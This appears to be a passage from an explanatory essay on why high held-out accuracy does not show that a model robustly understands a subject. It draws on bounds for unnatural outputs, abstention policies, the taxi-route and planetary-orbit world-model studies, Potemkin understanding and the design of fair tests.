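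*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof passed three checkers, each written in a different programming language, and that it contains no unproved steps and relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

The auditors also checked whether the formal statement matched the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for some Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces because their vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles. If the formal statement had required only a counterexample in some Banach space, Lean could have accepted a correct proof of something already known. The auditors traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces.

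A verifier checks only the property somebody has written down. A LaTeX compiler accepts "2 + 2 = 5". A test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in order will pass a program that always returns an empty list. A verifier can also reject correct work, as Lean does with a correct proof in ordinary English. Nobody has a complete set of rules to write down for the napkin sentences.

### Staying close to the data

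A system can also limit the damage from errors without learning to recognise them. Jessica Taylor (2015), in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, imagines a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom. It has learned a distribution *b* from ordinary burritos, and it makes new ones from another distribution *f*. Taylor measures how unnatural *f* is by the largest ratio of any burrito's probability under *f* to its probability under *b*. If that ratio is at most 2^k, *f* has at most *k* "bits of unnaturalness".

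Let *c*(*x*) be the harm that burrito *x* does, which is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_f[c] = \sum_x f(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; 2^k \sum_x b(x)\,c(x) = 2^k\,\mathbb{E}_b[c]$$

With *k* = 3, nothing becomes more than eight times as likely as before, so the expected harm rises at most eightfold. If one ordinary burrito in a million is poisonous, at most eight in a million of the machine's will be. This limit holds even if nobody gives the machine an example of a poisonous burrito or explains what poison is.

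Suppose the machine can build only some burritos, and it chooses among them in their natural proportions. If those burritos make up an eighth of the total probability, each becomes eight times as likely and *k* is 3. If they make up only a millionth, *k* is about 20, and the bound allows a millionfold increase in harm. Such an increase could happen if the few burritos the machine can build are the harmful ones.

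Choosing the most probable burritos would be no safer. A reply under the post points out that they would be small, cold and crystalline, because a warm burrito's atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways, so each arrangement is less probable. The densest point of a bell curve has the same problem.

Taylor objects that the method blocks harmless novelty as well as harmful novelty. Any new way of making burritos will produce some that were very unlikely under the old ways, so the machine may be stuck making near-copies. With *k* = 3 and human play as the reference, the same limit would have let AlphaGo play move 37 with a probability of at most 8 in 10,000. To play it with certainty, AlphaGo would have needed a *k* of about 13.3, which would have allowed 10,000 times the expected harm of human play.

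Taylor also worries about repetition. Ten independent burritos with 3 bits each can have 30 bits as a sequence, a factor of about a billion. If each burrito causes harm separately, the total expected harm still rises at most eightfold. But if the harm depends on the combination, as when the burritos together spell out a dangerous message, only the billionfold bound applies.

The guarantee is also weak when the distribution it starts from contains many errors. In the earlier birthday example, the base model made errors 19.9% of the time. Eight times that is more than 100%, so a bound based on that model would guarantee nothing.

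Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, proposed a related idea called conservative concepts. An ordinary learner looks for a simple rule that covers the examples, but that rule may also cover strange items nobody thought about. A conservative learner looks for a simple rule that covers the examples and as little else as possible. The system then acts only on items well inside that rule's boundary.

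This resembles the size principle, but it doesn't depend on random sampling when used as a policy of caution. It still needs a way to balance simplicity against tightness, because the tightest rule accepts only the training examples. It also has the same drawback as Taylor's limit, because it rejects unusual but harmless burritos along with the poisonous ones.

### Passing the question on

A system can abstain on a doubtful item instead of accepting or rejecting it. In one version of the problem studied by Hanneke and colleagues, the generator may produce a dummy symbol in place of something that might be invalid. Abstaining adds no information by itself, but it helps if the question then goes to someone who knows more or can find out.

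A learner with a list of candidate rules for what is valid can accept an item if every rule that fits the data allows it, reject it if none does, and ask about the rest. In the multiples example, after seeing 4, 8 and 12, it would accept 16 and ask about 6 and 7. It never makes a mistake as long as the true rule is on the list. But if it knows only that at most one number is invalid, it has to ask about every unseen number.

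Whether asking an expert is worthwhile depends on how common valid new items and mistakes are. The birdwatching club received 594 correct reports of new species and 100 mistaken ones. Suppose the club loses 20 points for accepting a mistake, 5 for rejecting a correct report, and 1 for asking an expert who is always right.

| Policy for reports of new species | 594 correct, 100 mistaken | 10 correct, 100 mistaken |
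|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reject all | 2,970 | 50 |
| Ask about all | 694 | 110 |

The club should ask in the first case and reject the reports without asking in the second. It can use its file of correct sightings to estimate how many valid novelties to expect, but it needs another source to estimate the number of mistakes.

Abstention also depends on recognising which items are doubtful. Language models often answer questions they should decline, and when a model confidently repeats the same error, its user has no reason to ask anyone else. But when a model does pass a question on and someone answers it, the answer is a new labelled example for an item that the available data couldn't settle.

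## What do these limits mean for claims that a model understands?

A system that passes doubtful cases to an expert needn't understand them itself. But people often claim that a model understands a subject, usually on the basis of its test scores. Whether scores can support that claim depends on what "understand" means.

Here, robust understanding of a subject means the ability to tell valid items from invalid ones, even when they are unlike the training data. Someone who has never seen either napkin sentence, but accepts the sneezing one and rejects the disappearing one, shows some robust understanding of English verbs. The ability comes in degrees and may extend to some kinds of unfamiliar items but not others. The definition does not involve consciousness.

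Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use nearly the same definition but make it all-or-nothing. For them, understanding a concept means marking every relevant string as valid or invalid exactly as the correct rules would. They contrast this with a looser use, now common, in which a good benchmark score counts as a sign of understanding. They point out that when a classifier does well on X-rays, nobody concludes that it understands vision.

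Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding, which also requires finding the mechanism behind the data, such as Newton's law of gravity. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) credit a model with representing its world if its internal structure matches the world's and the model uses that structure, even if it sometimes does so badly.

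### The argument in premises

Many claims of understanding rest on held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on data from the same source as the training data that the developers set aside for testing. The case against relying on it has three premises:

1. Robust understanding requires sorting valid items from invalid ones when they are unlike the training data.
2. Accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution doesn't test this.
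3. Valid examples alone don't determine how a learner should sort such items.

It follows that high held-out accuracy doesn't establish robust understanding in a model that has learned from valid examples alone.

The first premise is true by definition. The third comes from the two-worlds argument and the theorems on learning from positive examples. The third premise is necessary because, if the data allowed only one boundary between valid and invalid, any learner that fitted the data well enough would have found it, and a good score would be enough to show that it had.

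The second premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose one held-out item in a thousand is unusual, and a model is right on 99.9% of ordinary items but only half of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 99.85%. If one item in five is unusual in actual use, the model's accuracy there is 89.9%.

A model can even score well without learning anything about its subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces tall, in which play goes on until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions in which no column is full is

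$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

A model that ignores the game and picks a column at random is certain to make a legal move in all of these positions.

The conclusion concerns evidence. It doesn't say that models lack robust understanding, and a model with a score of 99.85% may sort unusual items perfectly. By Bayes' rule, a high score multiplies the odds that a model understands by

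$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{understands})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{doesn't understand})}$$

If models that don't understand also tend to score highly, this ratio is close to 1 and the score says little.

The ratio is often large for people. Mancoridis and colleagues use haiku to explain why. People misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, such as believing that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and someone who believes this gets every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the common misunderstandings. The researchers call the smallest such set of questions a keystone. A language model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, and a keystone designed for people won't necessarily catch them. When a model passes the keystone but still misunderstands the concept, they call the result a potemkin, after the sham villages in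 the story of Potemkin.

### A model of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested the second premise on taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N, NW, E". They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. They trained one model only on shortest routes, a second on routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, as they might seem in traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

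On held-out trips, nearly 100% of each model's top predictions were legal turns. The researchers then introduced detours: at each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. A detour is therefore valid but new, at least to a model that has seen only shortest routes.

| Share of routes that stayed valid | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
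|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on varied shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

All three models looked almost equally good before the detours. The first two then collapsed, and the third held up well until at least half the turns were detours.

Another test, called compression, uses pairs of taxi routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are valid after both routes, and the test checks whether a model accepts the same ones after each. A perfect model would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

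The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. For the random-walk model, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's picture of Manhattan was incoherent.

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same random-walk model in 2026 and found a good map. They calculated the typical pattern of internal activity for each intersection and used these patterns to read off the taxi's position. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used the patterns, they took 200 scenes in which the taxi was one turn from its destination. They replaced the pattern for its true position with that of another intersection, from which a different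 turn led to the same destination. In 93% of scenes, the model then chose the turn that was right for the false position, which it never did without the edit.

The model made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,000 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened mostly on long trips. In the test used to draw the maps, 5.4% of positions were at least 60 turns into a trip and still at least 20 turns from the destination, compared with 0.1% in the training distribution.

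Their analysis also changes what the compression score means. They checked 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, including 94 whose continuations failed the test. In every pair, the model's internal activity gave the correct intersection for both routes, so the failures arose on the difficult stretch that followed.

So the claim that the random-walk model had an incoherent map doesn't hold, but there is still evidence that the model is fragile. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harsh version of the detour test, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Both gains required someone to tell the model where the taxi was. The models trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. The same method could read off the position that reliably for only 12.7% of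 intersections in one and 17.1% in the other.

More training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours on 75% of turns, an ordinary transformer stayed valid on 85% of routes, and one that also learned to predict its own next internal state stayed valid on 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains from predicting several turns at once, but its tests used detours on only 1% of turns.

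Teoh and colleagues improved the models, but their results still support the second premise. Models trained with each of their four methods scored 100% on held-out next turns, so that score couldn't distinguish between the methods. Yet success with detours ranged from 85% to 95%, and compression from 0.32 to 0.71.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary motion, a subject in which scientists had already moved from prediction to explanation. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of force. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. For solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

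They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. Across five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

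which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the model lacked what Liu and colleagues call understanding. It bears less directly on robust understanding as defined above, because one can use Kepler's ellipses to sort possible orbits from impossible ones without any notion of force. A direct test of robust understanding would have presented the model with possible and impossible orbits of unfamiliar shapes.

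The same researchers found a similar shortcut in Othello. They took models trained on game records and fine-tuned them to predict the board. The predicted board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true one. A model can therefore pass a test of legal moves even if it gets only part of the board right.

Liu and colleagues traced the missing force law to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which ones were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see.

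That last choice decided what the model learned. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the next one. A model that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. The researchers used probes to look for both kinds of quantity inside the models, and measured the fit with R², which is 1 when a probe recovers a quantity perfectly.

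| Past positions visible | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the force-based model, so selecting for accuracy would have favored the one with less understanding by Liu and colleagues' standard. They speculate that a force-based model would work better in situations far outside its training data.

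Their result shows that a general-purpose network can find the law if it has a suitable inductive bias. But they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. They also gave every simulated sun the same pull. If the pull varied, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine the third, and this bias would fail.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to apply each concept by deciding whether an example fitted it, producing an example under given constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

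The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1, which means the models got about 27% of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled in a missing line with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. This looks more like a failure to use a concept than a lack of one, much as the taxi model had a map but lost track of its position on it. The researchers count this as a failure of understanding because no person would give that combination of answers.

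They didn't give the same tasks to people, though. They point to mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and this is convincing for rhyme. It is less convincing for the psychology questions, which asked whether posts on a Reddit forum showed a particular bias. Behavioural scientists supplied the right answers, and ordinary people who can define a bias might also disagree about whether a post shows it.

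The researchers tried a stricter standard, crediting a model with understanding a concept only if it could define the concept and classify several examples correctly. The model's success on ten further questions improved only modestly.

The models in that experiment are now well behind the best ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested newer models in 2026, but they measured whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, so their results don't show how far the gap between defining and applying has closed. The results do show that some unevenness remained. On the "none of the above" test, GPT-5.2 did hardly better than guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 out of 1. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such results, because when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 tests from across their collection five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common verdict.

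### Objections to the premises

People also mistake novelties for errors, as professional commentators who understood Go did with AlphaGo's move 37. If robust understanding required sorting novelties from errors perfectly, nobody would have it, so a single absurd mistake doesn't prove that a model understands nothing. This is a good objection to the all-or-nothing definition, but not to one that allows degrees. One can still compare how well a model and a competent person sort unfamiliar cases, and the result varies by subject. On the IntPhys 2 videos, for example, people did far better than any V-JEPA model.

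Another objection is that a model's inductive bias may select the right boundary even though the data leaves several open. This can happen, as it does in Liu and colleagues' two-position model and in every child who learns to accept new sentences. It is consistent with the third premise, which is only that the data doesn't select the boundary alone. But a claim that a model has the right bias needs its own evidence, and held-out accuracy is poor evidence, since Teoh and colleagues' four models had different biases and the same score. Still, if a type of model has sorted unfamiliar cases correctly in several subjects where the answers are known, it is reasonable to expect it to do so in a similar subject, with less confidence the more the new subject differs.

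The objection from broad data challenges the second premise. If a model has trained on almost everything people write, few of their questions will be unlike its training data. The taxi experiments partly support this. The random walks were far more varied than the shortest routes, and the model trained on random walks was barely affected by detours on 10% of turns. There were also about thirty times as many random walks, though, so variety may not be the only reason. For everyday use, then, held-out accuracy on broad data can justify a claim that a model is reliable.

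It can't justify the same claim about cases that remain rare. The long trips that the random-walk model failed on contained only familiar streets and legal turns, in an unusual combination. People who use models for research want cases that nobody has written about.

The strongest objection is that the argument describes models hardly anyone uses. Current language models also learn from human corrections, tests their programs must pass, and answers that software can check. The third premise is about learning from valid examples alone, so as stated it doesn't apply to these models. This limits the argument to base models and other systems that learn only by prediction, such as the taxi and orbit models.

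The second premise still applies to models with feedback. If the feedback came from one range of problems, a good score on more problems from that range doesn't show how the model sorts problems outside it. But with feedback, better evidence becomes available. When Lean accepted the proof about invariant subspaces, which no earlier text contained, it confirmed that a model could produce something new and valid in a famously hard subject. That is much stronger evidence of mathematical understanding than any held-out score.

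A model's published proofs are mainly evidence that it can produce valid items. A model that proposes many arguments and lets Lean reject the bad ones may be a worse judge than those proofs suggest. These limits do little to weaken the claim that a model and a checker together can reliably tell new valid proofs from invalid ones. To show that the model can do this alone, one would have to ask for its verdict before running the checker. Success with proofs also does not carry over to tasks without a checker, such as judging research proposals.

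### What a fair test would contain

A fair test needs valid and invalid items of both familiar and unusual kinds. For English sentences, it might include these:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | She swept the napkin off the table | The key to the cabinets are rusty |
| Unusual | She sneezed the napkin off the table | She arrived the napkin off the table |

A model that rejects whatever is unusual gets the usual valid sentences and the unusual invalid ones right, and the other two kinds wrong. It would score 100% on a test that contained only the first two kinds. Researchers should therefore report results for each of the four kinds separately, and the unusual valid sentences should be about as unusual as the unusual invalid ones.

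The testers also have to know that the items are unlike the training data. This is easy when they train the model themselves, as in the taxi experiments. For commercial models they can use material written after training ended. Mancoridis and colleagues did this by taking some of their literature questions from recent poetry competitions. But a new poem may still closely resemble poems in the training data, so recency alone doesn't show that an item is novel.

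The model should judge items one at a time, because matched pairs make the task easier, and any threshold should be fixed beforehand. The right answers should come from rules, experiments or independent experts, not from the model's agreement with itself, since a model can be consistently wrong.

The format of a test of understanding must not itself cause failures. VentureBeat describes a dispute over an Apple study in which reasoning models failed at hard puzzles. Critics argued that the models failed because the output limit left them too little room to write the full solution. Others replied that the study also found that extra reasoning made results worse on simple puzzles. Giving people the same items under the same conditions would help show whether a question is unclear or a task is unreasonably long.

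Testing the same knowledge in several ways also helps, since a model may define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to use it. When a model fails, looking inside it can help find the cause. The drawn maps suggested that the random-walk model had learned the wrong streets, which would call for better examples of streets, but Beckmann and colleagues' analysis suggests training it on more long trips that are still far from their destination.
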